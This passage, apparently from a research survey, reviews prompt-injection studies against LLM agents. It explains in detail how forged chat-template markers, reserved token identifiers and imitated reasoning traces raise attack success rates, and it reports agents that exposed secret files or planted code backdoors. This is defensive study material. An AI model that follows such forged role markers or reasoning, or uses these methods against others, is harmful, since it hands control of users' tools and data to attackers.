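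The plain version of the attack tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then gives it the attacker's task. The version with markers uses the same words, but puts the first part in a forged system message and the task in a forged user message. When the forged messages used each model's native template, the average success rate rose from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent and from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo. For Qwen3 on AgentDojo, it rose from 17.5% (95% CI 14.0–21.6%) to 54.8% (95% CI 49.8–59.7%), far more than sampling error could explain. Qwen3 also completed fewer of the users' own tasks, 28.3% under the version with markers compared with 50.9% under the plain version.

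### Native and foreign templates

Chang and colleagues then attacked each model with the other models' templates and with the template of Google's Gemma-3. No foreign template did better than the native one on any of the six models. On InjecAgent, foreign templates often did worse than no template at all. Llama-4 followed the instruction in 50.1% of cases without a template, but in only 14.0% to 40.5% with a foreign one. On AgentDojo, foreign templates more often did better than no template, though usually by a much smaller margin than the native one.

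Foreign templates were generally weak, with Kimi-K2 the main exception. On InjecAgent, it followed instructions in Qwen's template 53.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% for its own template and 15.6% for the plain attack. The two formats share an end-of-message marker, according to the lists Chang and colleagues published. This may explain the result, since anyone who copies Qwen's template also copies one of Kimi-K2's real markers. Kimi-K2's template also worked against Qwen3, succeeding in 47.0% of AgentDojo cases, only 8 points below Qwen3's own.

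At the other extreme, Grok-2's native template raised the attack success rate on InjecAgent only from 16.5% to 17.7%, which is within sampling error. Its format consists of one separator and ordinary labels such as "System", and Chang and colleagues think these weak boundaries give a forged message less authority. But on AgentDojo the native template raised the success rate from 6.1% to 19.3%, so the sparse format did not protect Grok-2 in general.

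To test whether resemblance explains these differences, Chang and colleagues ran each template's markers through a smaller model from the target's family and averaged its internal representations into one list of numbers. They measured the similarity of two templates by how closely their lists point in the same direction. Templates more similar to the target's own tended to succeed more often. For Qwen3, the success rates on AgentDojo, listed from the most similar template to the least, were 47.0% for Kimi-K2, 36.0% for gpt-oss, 27.3% for Llama-4, 15.4% for GLM-4.5 and 19.2% for Grok-2. Only the last two are out of order. The pattern was weaker for gpt-oss, which resisted most foreign templates. Chang and colleagues measured similarity for only three target models, so the relationship is suggestive and may not hold for other families.

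### What knowing the template is worth

These results allow an estimate of V, the value of format knowledge, for an attacker with one attempt. Against Qwen3 on AgentDojo, an attacker who picks one of the seven templates at random succeeds 31.6% of the time on average. One who knows the right template succeeds 54.8% of the time, so V is about 23 points. Against GLM-4.5 on InjecAgent, the native template succeeds 57.2% of the time and every foreign one at most 0.3%. A random pick therefore succeeds 8.3% of the time on average, and V is about 49 points.

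The table extends this calculation to all six models. An attacker who does not know the format can also send the plain instruction, so V is the native rate minus the higher of the plain rate and the random-template average.

| Target and benchmark | Plain | Random template | Native | V (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, InjecAgent | 8.6% | 14.3% | 39.4% | 25.1 |
| gpt-oss, InjecAgent | 0.2% | 2.2% | 14.1% | 11.9 |
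| Llama-4, InjecAgent | 50.1% | 32.7% | 79.3% | 29.2 |
| GLM-4.5, InjecAgent | 0.0% | 8.3% | 57.2% | 48.9 |
| Kimi-K2, InjecAgent | 15.6% | 32.0% | 67.3% | 35.3 |
| Grok-2, InjecAgent | 16.4% | 8.0% | 16.6% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3, AgentDojo | 17.5% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 23.2 |
| gpt-oss, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 10.8% | 51.4% | 40.6 |
| Llama-4, AgentDojo | 1.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.5, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 4.7% | 20.3% | 15.6 |
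| Kimi-K2, AgentDojo | 5.9% | 11.0% | 29.3% | 18.3 |
| Grok-2, AgentDojo | 6.2% | 5.3% | 19.3% | 13.1 |

Chang and colleagues did not try Gemma-3's template on Grok-2, or on GLM-4.5 in AgentDojo, so those three averages cover six templates.

An attacker who doesn't know which model is the target can do better than choosing a template at random by always using the one with the highest average success rate. If the target is equally likely to be any of the six models, the best fixed choice on AgentDojo is gpt-oss's template, which succeeds 18.0% of the time, compared with 32.4% when the attacker knows the right template. On InjecAgent, the best fixed choice is Kimi-K2's template, which succeeds 23.5% of the time, compared with 45.7%. By this measure, knowing the format raises the success rate by about 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and 22 on InjecAgent.

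Both attackers can also use a better attack than a bare instruction. For each task, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn conversation in which a user gradually explains why the attacker's request is necessary, and they placed the whole conversation in a single tool result. With plain speaker labels, this fake conversation succeeded against Qwen3 in 60.9% of AgentDojo cases, more than the 54.8% for a bare instruction in the native template. With native markers it succeeded in 80.5%, so V is about 20 points. Against Grok-2, the conversation succeeded in 23.7% of cases with plain labels and 24.7% with native markers, so V is 1 point, down from 13 with a bare instruction.

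Better attacks can also widen the gap. On InjecAgent, adding forged tool-call markers after the instruction raised the success rate on GLM-4.5 to 72.2%, while the fake conversation with plain labels succeeded 0.1% of the time. V is then about 64 points, if a random template is still the best an uninformed attacker can do. These estimates are probably too high, because nobody tried the fake conversation or the extra tool-call markers in a foreign template.

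### Mixing many templates

An attacker who does not know which model will process a document can put several templates into it. Chang and colleagues built such a mixture by joining all the candidate markers for each role in random order, so the sequence always includes the target's own marker. They tested it on Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama-4 in AgentDojo with five random orders. The mixture outperformed the plain attack on all three models, and its results varied much less than those of a single randomly chosen template. They write on the *ChatInject* project page (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) that the mixture matches the best single template.

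An attacker who knows only the list of candidates can achieve at least the mixture's success rate, M, so V is at most K − M. Where the mixture matches the native template, V is close to zero for this kind of attack. An operator who runs a public model then gains very little by keeping its name secret, even against an attacker with a single attempt.

The order of the markers still matters. In a further test, Chang and colleagues sorted them by similarity to the target's template. Success was higher and steadier when the target's own markers came first, and it changed little as the mixture grew from two templates to six. An attacker who doesn't know the target can't sort the markers this way, but could reasonably guess by putting those of the most popular models first. Knowing the right template therefore still has some value. The main drawback of adding more candidates is that the text becomes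 longer and more conspicuous.

Mixing works only if the right template is among the candidates. If an operator retrained a model on a private template, every template in the mixture would be foreign. The success rates of foreign templates in *ChatInject* roughly indicate what the operator would gain. Against GLM-4.5 on InjecAgent, foreign templates were useless, so a private format might have prevented nearly all of these attacks. Against Qwen3 on AgentDojo, the best foreign template came within 8 points of the native one, and a private format that happened to resemble a public one would give little protection. An attacker with many attempts could also search for a template that works. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) automated such a search in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*. Their method starts from variations on public templates and requires only the ability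 to query the target.

### Appearance and identifier

Yang and colleagues tested five open-weight models to separate the effect of a marker's text from the effect of its reserved identifier. They gave each model 296 short texts with tasks such as judging whether a review was positive, and appended to each text an instruction to output a particular string instead. In one condition, no markers preceded the instruction. In the others, they used the model's real markers to end the user's message, insert a short assistant reply and open a new user message containing the instruction. These conditions differed only in whether they encoded the markers as ordinary tokens or as reserved identifiers.

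On average, the attack succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with the markers as ordinary text and 99.9% with them as reserved identifiers. Adding the markers as text therefore raised the success rate by 30.4 percentage points, while switching to reserved identifiers raised it by only 7.1 more.

Nearly all of the average 7.1-point increase comes from one of the five models, Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, which obeyed 3.0% of the time without markers, 67.2% with markers written as ordinary text, and 100% with identifiers. The other four already obeyed at least 98% of the time with text markers, so identifiers could add at most two points.

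The result also depends on the wording of the injected instruction. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction that presented the string as a verification code the session required. Average compliance was 85.0% without markers, 92.0% with text and 90.8% with identifiers, so the markers' appearance added 7.0 points and the identifiers added nothing further. The high starting rate explains only part of this, because Ministral obeyed about two-thirds of the time in all three conditions and so had plenty of room to rise. Testing this instruction alone would have suggested that markers hardly matter.

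### When the system message warns the model

In these tests, the system message described the task but gave no warning about the text. Yang and colleagues then added a warning that the user message was data and that the model should ignore any instruction in it. The table compares results under the two system messages for the first injected instruction.

| Model | No warning: no marker | Marker as text | Identifier | Warning: no marker | Marker as text | Identifier |
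|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Average | 62.4% | 92.8% | 99.9% | 33.6% | 43.4% | 69.9% |

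On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped almost all plain injections, but forged markers with real identifiers still succeeded nearly every time. Without the identifiers, the same strings succeeded 50.0% of the time on Llama and 23.3% on Ministral. The identifiers therefore raised the success rate by 48 percentage points on Llama and 76 on Ministral, compared with 0.3 and 32.8 without the warning. A plausible explanation is that the warning covers "the user message", and a model that accepts the forged boundary treats the instruction as part of a new message.

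The other three models behaved differently. Once warned, Gemma resisted almost every injection, while the smaller gpt-oss model resisted almost none. Qwen3.8-27B followed the plain injection more often than either marked version, so an attacker would have done better against it without the markers.

The identifiers also mattered when Yang and colleagues forged a tool result instead of a user message. Only Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral have a format for tool results. Without the warning, Qwen3.8-27B obeyed 66.2% of the time when the markers were identifiers and 14.5% when they were text. With the warning, it obeyed 53.4% and 0.7% of the time, respectively. The usual protective setting does not cover these markers.

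By contrast, a forged system message worked better without real identifiers. When Yang and colleagues turned its markers from identifiers into ordinary text, average success without the warning rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, and success on Llama rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. They don't explain why. In the Llama version, the forged block ends by opening an empty user message, so with real identifiers the model may have responded to that message instead.

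### The same comparison in agents

Outputting a string is an easy task, but Zhan and colleagues made the comparison on InjecAgent, where the attack succeeds only if the model calls a harmful tool. Their forged block closes the tool result, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction and then reopens a user message. Encoding the block's markers as ordinary text adds 7 to 33 tokens, which might itself change the model's behavior. As a control, they kept the markers' real identifiers and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result to add the same number of tokens. This changed the attack's success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

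These are the success rates for the benchmark's "direct harm" cases:

| Model | Plain role labels | Marker as text | Reserved identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 39.7% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 26.2% | 85.0% |

For Llama, GLM-4.5 and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, most of the attack's strength came from the identifiers. They added 58 to 60 points on these cases and 39 to 66 points on cases where the attacker wanted to steal data. On Llama and Seed-OSS, real markers sent as text did slightly worse than plain labels. For Qwen3-8B, however, most of the effect came from the text.

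Qwen3-8B appears to recognize a forged boundary written as ordinary text by reasoning about it. When Zhan and colleagues turned its reasoning off, the success rate with markers as text fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with identifiers rose slightly. The advantage of identifiers over text therefore grew from 8 to 50 percentage points. Real identifiers seem to change the model's behavior directly, without the model having to interpret them.

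The gaps were smaller on complete AgentDojo tasks, where attacks succeed less often. On 409 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks, the identifiers raised the attack success rate by 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. In the banking tasks, Llama completed the attacker's goal 22.5% of the time with identifiers and 6.7% without them.

Deng and colleagues reported that the identifiers make no difference. When they split the markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement and got nearly the same result, but on their data the same splitting reduced attack success by 54 points. The two measures differ because the probability is calculated on the assumption that the model is about to call some tool, and when Qwen3-8B does call one, it almost always chooses the attacker's.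 The calculation therefore leaves out the cases in which the model calls no tool.

Zhan and colleagues also tested what makes the identifier effective by keeping the forged prompt unchanged and replacing only the lists of learned numbers that represent the markers inside the model. When they used the list for another reserved token, which has a different function in the format, the attack remained about as strong on both models they tested, succeeding 86.9% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 96.1% on Llama. On Llama, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time even with the list for the most similar ordinary token.

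Training for conversation probably creates this effect. Zhan and colleagues compared three models trained to follow instructions with earlier versions that lacked this training. All three trained models favored the attacker's tool more when the markers were real identifiers, but none of the earlier versions did.

### How exact the marker has to be

If the server encodes typed markers as ordinary tokens, knowing their exact spelling helps an attacker little on most models. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the warning in place, attacks using misspelled markers succeeded 54.1% of the time on Llama and 23.0% on Ministral, about as often as attacks using correctly spelled markers in ordinary tokens.

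Zhan and colleagues made an even smaller change by capitalizing the first letter of each marker. On Llama, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, this changed the success rate of markers sent as text by less than 5 points. It reduced the rate by about 10 points on Qwen3-32B and by 39 on Qwen3-8B. So knowing the exact spelling still helps attackers against some Qwen models even when the server blocks the identifiers.

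Attackers can also use the weights to find ordinary tokens whose embeddings are close to those of a real marker. After Zhan and colleagues had blocked the identifiers, such tokens restored most of the attack's effect on three of the four models. Hiding the template alone would not stop this, but hiding the weights would make the search much harder.

### What the *ChatInject* advantage consists of

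*ChatInject* cannot directly separate the effect of a marker's appearance from the effect of its reserved identifier, because Chang and colleagues ran the models through OpenRouter, which passes text to other companies' servers. Together AI hosted Qwen3, gpt-oss and Llama-4, while Z.AI, Moonshot and xAI hosted their own models. Zhan and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot observe how such servers encode a string. They confirmed that version 0.11.0 of the serving software vLLM turns markers in tool results into reserved identifiers, but the hosting companies may have used other software or cleaned the text first.

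Chang and colleagues tried rewriting the markers in Unicode characters that look almost the same to a person. The attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell from 54.8% to 17.5% for Qwen3, from 51.4% to 0.3% for gpt-oss and from 17.2% to 1.5% for Llama-4, about the same as for the plain attack. So visual similarity to a human reader is not enough for the markers to work. But the substitution removes any reserved identifier and also replaces the ordinary tokens with unusual ones, so either change could have caused the drop.

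The evidence for GLM-4.5 is better, though indirect. In *ChatInject*, the native template succeeded on 57.3% of InjecAgent cases and foreign templates on almost none. When Zhan and colleagues ran GLM-4.5 themselves, native markers sent as text succeeded 11.1% of the time on direct harm and 27.2% on data theft, while those sent as identifiers succeeded 71.5% and 92.3% of the time. The two teams used different forged blocks, but the 57.3% rate is hard to explain unless Z.AI's server produced real identifiers.

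Another comparison by Zhan and colleagues is less convincing. They note that their 71.5% on GLM-4.5 matches a figure from *ChatInject*, but the only 71.5% for GLM-4.5 in that paper's main results comes from the fake conversation, whereas Zhan and colleagues injected a single instruction.

For the other models, it is uncertain how much of the native advantage comes from the markers' text rather than their identifiers. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that text alone could account for much of the advantage on the larger Qwen3 model in *ChatInject*. But that model has 235 billion parameters, and Zhan and colleagues found that the identifiers mattered more at 32 billion than at 8 billion. The advantage in *ChatInject* probably comes from both, with identifiers contributing more than text on GLM-4.5. An operator could remove the part that comes from identifiers by changing how the server encodes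 messages, without hiding the template.

### Reasoning markers

Forged reasoning also had uneven effects across models. Chang and colleagues put a very short piece of forged reasoning, which expressed agreement, between the target model's own reasoning markers. On AgentDojo, this raised the success rate from 54.8% to 66.1% for Qwen3 and from 20.3% to 24.8% for GLM-4.5, but for gpt-oss the rate fell from 51.4% to 48.6%. The experiment added the markers and the agreement together, so it cannot show which helped.

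Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026), in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, tested the same forged reasoning with and without role markers. They gave three newer models a database of 150 fictional customers and told them not to share personal details. The attacker, writing as the user, supplied forged reasoning that justified disclosure and then asked for the data. They ran 100 such messages ten times each. GLM-5.3-Flash leaked data in 13.4% of runs with the markers and 3.8% without them. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 13.5% and 9.8%. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they were 10.6% and 11.8%, a difference within sampling error.

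The markers had a larger effect on agents. Illendula and colleagues hid forged reasoning in a business document that an agent had to summarize. They based the forged text on the target model's own reasoning traces. MiniMax-M2.5 opened a connection that exposed secret files in 42% of runs with the markers and 8% without them. It added a backdoor to a code repository in 50% of runs with the markers and 10% without them. GLM-5.2 exposed the files in 16% of runs with the markers and 2% without them, and it never added the backdoor. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

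These markers can help an attacker even if knowing the particular model's format does not. Illendula and colleagues note that the Qwen3 and GLM-4 families use the same pair of reasoning markers, so someone who has seen either format can guess the other. The markers made no difference when the document gave the same malicious task as a direct instruction instead of as reasoning. Neither agent carried it out in any run, with or without them.

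## Experiments that vary the reasoning style

An outsider can forge reasoning without using any markers. Ye and colleagues ran a larger test of the attack from their entry in OpenAI's red-teaming contest. For each harmful request, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a paragraph in the target model's reasoning style that ended in a decision to comply, typically because an invented policy allowed it. They put the request and the paragraph in a single user message and sent it once, without refining it.

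Ye and colleagues tested the two gpt-oss models and four closed OpenAI models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The requests alone succeeded at most 4% of the time. Adding the forged reasoning raised the average success rate to about 60%, and to more than 80% on both gpt-oss models. The same attack succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2, which are open-weight models from other companies.

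In the agent test, researchers hid a command to upload a file of secrets in 100 Wikipedia pages and asked an agent to summarize each page. Any attempt to upload the file counted as a success, even if the upload failed. The command alone succeeded 26% of the time on the smaller gpt-oss model and at most 2% of the time on the others. When a paragraph of forged reasoning followed the command, it succeeded 56% to 70% of the time on every model.

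### Bad arguments in a familiar style

The forged paragraph gives the model a reason to comply and sounds like the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues varied these two features separately.

The first experiment kept the reasoning style but made the reasons absurd. In these forgeries, a request for drug synthesis instructions was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin. The absurd forgeries succeeded 60% of the time and the plausible ones 63%.

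They then kept the argument but removed the style, by asking the model that had written each forgery to reword it in more normal language. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the drop was large on all six OpenAI models. Removing the style therefore lowered the success rate by 51 percentage points, compared with 3 for removing the sensible argument.

Further rewrites for the smaller gpt-oss model changed one feature at a time. Replacing "we" and "us" lowered the success rate only from 61% to 58%. Replacing "The user", which often opens this model's traces, lowered it to 42%, and replacing the five most typical phrases had the same effect. Turning the clipped fragments into standard sentences lowered it to 26%. The 61% starting point is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which the same model complied more than 80% of the time, so the order of these effects is more informative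 than their exact size.

The full rewrite also changed more than style. The model was instructed to avoid repetition and unusual terminology, which may have removed some of the policy vocabulary that the target had learned to associate with safety decisions. The 51 points also don't measure how much an attacker gains from knowing a particular model's style, because an attacker who doesn't know it can imitate another model's style instead of writing neutral prose.

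### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues attribute these results to role confusion, in which the model mistakes the forged paragraph for its own reasoning. To look for this confusion inside the model, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers whose input is the list of numbers the model computes for each token.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe. Reasoning nearly always appears between reasoning markers and also sounds like reasoning, so a probe could learn to detect either one. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text and made five otherwise identical copies of each, with the markers for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. They added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role, and left the markers themselves out of the training data. The probe could then tell the copies apart only by the markers'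 effect on the tokens after them.

For a token with internal representation h, the probe estimates the probability of the reasoning role as

P(reasoning | h) = exp(w_reasoning · h + b_reasoning) / Σ_r exp(w_r · h + b_r)

where the sum covers all the roles, and training sets the weights w and the constant b for each one. Ye and colleagues call this probability CoTness, after "chain of thought". It is simpler to call it the reasoning score, and to call the corresponding probability for the user role the user score.

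In a conversation with the smaller gpt-oss model about growing tomatoes, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average reasoning score of 85% with the correct markers in place and 83% with every marker removed. When the entire conversation was put inside one user message, the text that had been the model's reasoning still had a reasoning score of 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

A probe that had learned only the effect of markers was thus responding to text with no reasoning markers around it. This is probably because reasoning style and markers change the model's internal representation in a similar way, with style having the stronger effect when the two disagree. Ordinary training would not prevent this, because markers and style agree in normal conversations. The situation is similar in the two-layer transformers that Edelman and colleagues studied.

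A cue can be as small as a missing space. In the gpt-oss template, reasoning begins immediately after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. The tokenizer gives "The" without a leading space a different number from "The" in the middle of a line, and only the version without the space strongly raises the reasoning score. Anyone with the tokenizer can see this difference, though someone reading the trace would never notice it.

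### How well the scores predict success

On the StrongREJECT attacks, the forged paragraphs had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries score higher than real traces because they contain more of the style's typical features.

Ye and colleagues then grouped all 626 attempts by reasoning score. Half the attempts were in the original style and half were reworded. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% of the time in the highest. The scores come from the input alone, before the model writes anything.

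They ran a similar test with an ordinary injected command, putting the same words in 212 different wrappers. Some wrappers were plain-English statements that the text came from the user or from a tool. Others used message headers from 14 other models' chat templates. In 1,000 trials on the smaller gpt-oss model, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Wrappers that named the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Foreign templates may sometimes have worked for Chang and colleagues because the templates' headers contain the word "user" where a role name normally appears.

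The user score also predicted success among wrappers that declared the same role. In a regression that controlled for the declared role, each 10-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

### What the probes cannot settle

The range from 9% to 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a score that only separated original-style forgeries from reworded ones would produce almost the same range. Original-style forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time on gpt-oss, and reworded ones succeeded about 10% of the time on average across the six models.

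Mogford, a professional red-teamer who repeated the experiments on the smaller gpt-oss model, found evidence of this problem. The main effects went in the same direction as in the original experiments, but the reasoning score did not predict success among texts of the same style. About 95% of the internal difference between original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe reads. Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it.

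To test whether the score measures something that drives the model's behavior, Mogford changed the model's internal representations on 16 harmful requests while leaving the text alone. Shifting the representations along the probe's reasoning direction changed the score but hardly affected compliance. Shifting them along a direction built to separate successful attacks from failed ones also had little effect, so the method was too weak to show whether the reasoning direction influences the decision. A stronger method, replacing the forgery's whole representation with that of its reworded version, cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much.

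One of the paper's authors, replying to Mogford, agreed that the probe measures a consequence of role confusion, not its cause. The author based the causal claim mainly on the wrapper experiment, arguing that it changes only the command's declared source, so anything that raises both the user score and compliance would have to be the perceived role or a part of it. The author conceded that the forged-reasoning experiment is harder to interpret because rewording changes many things at once. The wrapper argument is stronger, but a wrapper might also make a command stand out from the surrounding web page, and the command could succeed for that reason.

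The evidence is also narrower for reasoning than for user text. Ye and colleagues used probes on four open-weight models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters: both gpt-oss models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and a Qwen3 model. On all four, real user messages placed inside tool markers still had user scores of 76% to 88% and tool scores below 20%. But that comparison covered only user and assistant text. The detailed results on reasoning come from the smaller gpt-oss model, whose internal representation, they write, separates reasoning from other roles unusually well. A linear probe works only if a straight boundary can separate the roles, and in the models they tried, such a boundary was less common for reasoning than for user and assistant text.

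Position can matter as much as style. In the same gpt-oss model, unmarked text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100% as system text, while a genuine system message that began 100 tokens later scored about 5%. Markers therefore seem to be a weak signal of role in this model, even when nobody is imitating a style.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the probes to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, which were not among the original four models. It found that successful injections stood out more from harmless text than failed ones did, but it measured resemblance to system text, not to reasoning.

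### A model's own traces and another model's

Illendula and colleagues directly compared imitations of different models. Their agent experiment with the business document also included reasoning traces from the other model. The table compares results for those traces, the target's own traces, and ordinary instructions on the same two tasks: opening a connection that exposes secret files and adding a backdoor to a code repository.

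| Target and task | Own trace, markers | Own trace, no markers | Other model's trace, markers | Other model's trace, no markers | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, connection | 42% | 8% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, backdoor | 50% | 10% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, connection | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2, backdoor | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On MiniMax-M2.5, the model's own trace worked about two to three and a half times as often as GLM's when both had markers. On the connection task, its own trace worked 42% of the time and GLM's worked 20% of the time. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 29% to 56% and 11% to 33%, so that difference is fairly uncertain. The difference on the backdoor task is clearer.

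The forged traces were also harder for the user to notice, because in most conditions the agents didn't mention them in their final response, whereas they usually warned the user about the ordinary instructions. Illendula and colleagues conclude that markers make agents more likely to leave out the trace. Their figures support this for MiniMax's trace, which GLM-5.2 failed to mention in 92% of connection runs with markers and 22% without. For GLM's trace, markers made little difference or made the omission slightly less likely.

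These results give a rough estimate of how much it helps an attacker to know the target's style. Suppose the target is equally likely to be either model, and the attacker has one attempt and always uses markers. On the connection task, an attacker who knows the target and picks the better trace succeeds 29% of the time on average, 8 percentage points more than one who always uses MiniMax's trace (21%). On the backdoor task, MiniMax's trace works better against both models, so knowing the target doesn't help. An attacker who had only GLM's trace would do worse than the informed attacker by 11 points on the connection task and 19 on the backdoor task.

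Illendula and colleagues advise organizations to limit what they reveal about which models they use. These figures suggest that doing so has a modest benefit against an attacker who has collected traces from the likely candidates. Two models are too few to say how large the benefit would be in general.

### The plan inside the trace

A model's own trace can differ from another model's in its plan as well as its style. Illendula and colleagues obtained each trace by asking the model to carry out the tasks in the ordinary instructions and copying what it wrote while working. The trace therefore includes the model's plan, such as the order of the steps and the commands it would choose. MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed its own trace more often because it could easily continue a plan it would have made anyway.

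Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose swapping plans and styles. An experimenter could rewrite GLM's plan in MiniMax's style, and vice versa, then test all four combinations on both models. If style is what matters, GLM's plan in MiniMax's style should work about as well on MiniMax as the original trace.

They also used just one text per style for each task. The 50 runs measure how consistently a model reacts to that text, but not how much success would vary among traces from the same model. The GLM trace may have been a poor one for the backdoor task, where it failed even on GLM-5.2.

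The complete failure of the ordinary instructions is similarly ambiguous. They were written as a security exercise with numbered steps, whereas the traces described work already under way. That difference in content could explain part of the result, but probably not all of it, because the reworded forgeries that Ye and colleagues tested kept the same argument and still lost most of their effect.

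### Whether style outweighs markers

Ye and colleagues write that style outweighs markers when the two conflict, while Illendula and colleagues found that adding markers increased success on MiniMax-M2.5 about fivefold. Much of this disagreement arises because the two teams varied different markers.

Ye and colleagues claim that the genuine markers the server puts around a user message or tool result fail to stop reasoning-like text inside from registering as reasoning. Illendula and colleagues left the genuine markers in place and added forged reasoning markers inside the document. A model could easily ignore a genuine tool marker far back in the sequence and still respond to a forged reasoning marker right next to the text. Ye and colleagues put no reasoning markers in their main forgeries, so their results do not show how much such markers would have added.

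However, Ye and colleagues also make the stronger claim that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being in it. If that were true of every model, adding markers to a trace that a model had written itself would have little effect. The fivefold increase on MiniMax-M2.5 shows that the stronger claim does not hold for that model in this setting.

The results without markers are also far apart. Ye and colleagues found that forged reasoning alone succeeded 74% of the time on MiniMax-M2, while Illendula and colleagues found rates of 8% and 10% on MiniMax-M2.5. The later model may have had better safety training. The tasks also differed, since one test only required the model to answer a harmful question, while the other required an agent to complete a harmful operation from start to finish. The exaggerated imitations may also have been more convincing than real traces, as their reasoning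 scores on gpt-oss would suggest, but neither team measured reasoning scores on a MiniMax model.

It is also unclear how much of the marker effect comes from reserved identifiers. Illendula and colleagues compared text with and without markers, but did not vary whether the server encoded the markers as identifiers or as ordinary tokens. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning markers are among the markers that the usual protective setting most often leaves open to forgery. If identifiers caused most of the effect on MiniMax-M2.5, an operator could remove it by encoding message content differently, leaving only the 8% to 10% from style.

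One result suggests that a marker can work even after a developer stops using it. Reasoning moved to a separate channel in GLM-5, yet in the customer-database test, the older markers more than tripled the rate at which GLM-5.3-Flash leaked data. The largest increase, from 1.2% to 17.5%, was for prompts that imitated the structure of the model's output. Illendula and colleagues think the model may have retained the association from earlier training. If so, replacing a public format with a private one would not by itself stop a model from responding to the old markers.

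### Whether reasoning styles converge

The value of knowing a particular model's reasoning style depends on how much styles differ between models. Ye and colleagues report that the reasoning of several model families had become so similar that they could use one set of style samples for most of their targets. When a developer hid the raw traces, Ye and colleagues used prompts that made some of the reasoning appear in the visible answer. Illendula and colleagues found uneven transfer between just two models.

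Both findings are compatible with a larger study of reasoning traces that involved no attacks. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) collected 44,662 traces from 12 models in six families, on problems in areas such as mathematics, science and programming. They took the first three words of each sentence, kept the openings that occurred often and on several kinds of problem, and grouped them by meaning. All 12 models used all seven of the resulting groups, which included going back to correct an error, trying out a hypothesis and drawing a conclusion.

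The traces were still easy to tell apart. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on how often and in what order each model made these moves, together with its typical phrases. It identified the right model 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Many of its errors were between related models. For example, it attributed 41% of the traces from one model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to another model also trained on R1's output.

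So reasoning styles have converged on a common set of moves but still differ. An attacker can probably get the general pattern from any recent reasoning model, but needs samples from the target or a close relative to get the wording right. The rewrites by Ye and colleagues suggest that both the pattern and the wording matter, since clipped sentences had the largest effect and one two-word phrase accounted for 19 points.

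The classifier cannot show how much these differences affect a target model. Similarity between two styles is the same in both directions, yet GLM's trace worked on MiniMax-M2.5 up to 20% of the time, while MiniMax's trace worked on GLM-5.2 at most 2% of the time. This is partly because GLM-5.2 resisted nearly everything, including its own trace on the backdoor task. How much an attacker gains from using the right style therefore also depends on how readily the target accepts forged reasoning in any style.

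### Tampered reasoning in arithmetic

If models trust text that looks like their own earlier reasoning, the effect should also appear in tasks unrelated to safety. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) tested this with arithmetic in *Process or Result?*. They had DeepSeek-R1 solve problems such as multiplying an eight-digit number by a seven-digit one, then changed one or more digits of the result in its trace but left the steps unchanged. They gave the problem and the altered trace, introduced as the model's "previous thought", to five models that had each shown they could solve the problem unaided.

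They measured how far a model adopted the error with the rate

r = D / (2D − C)

where D is the number of altered digits and C is the number of those that the model copied into its answer. The rate is 0.5 if the model copies none of them and 1 if it copies all of them. If it copies one of two altered digits, the rate is 2 / (4 − 1), or about 0.67.

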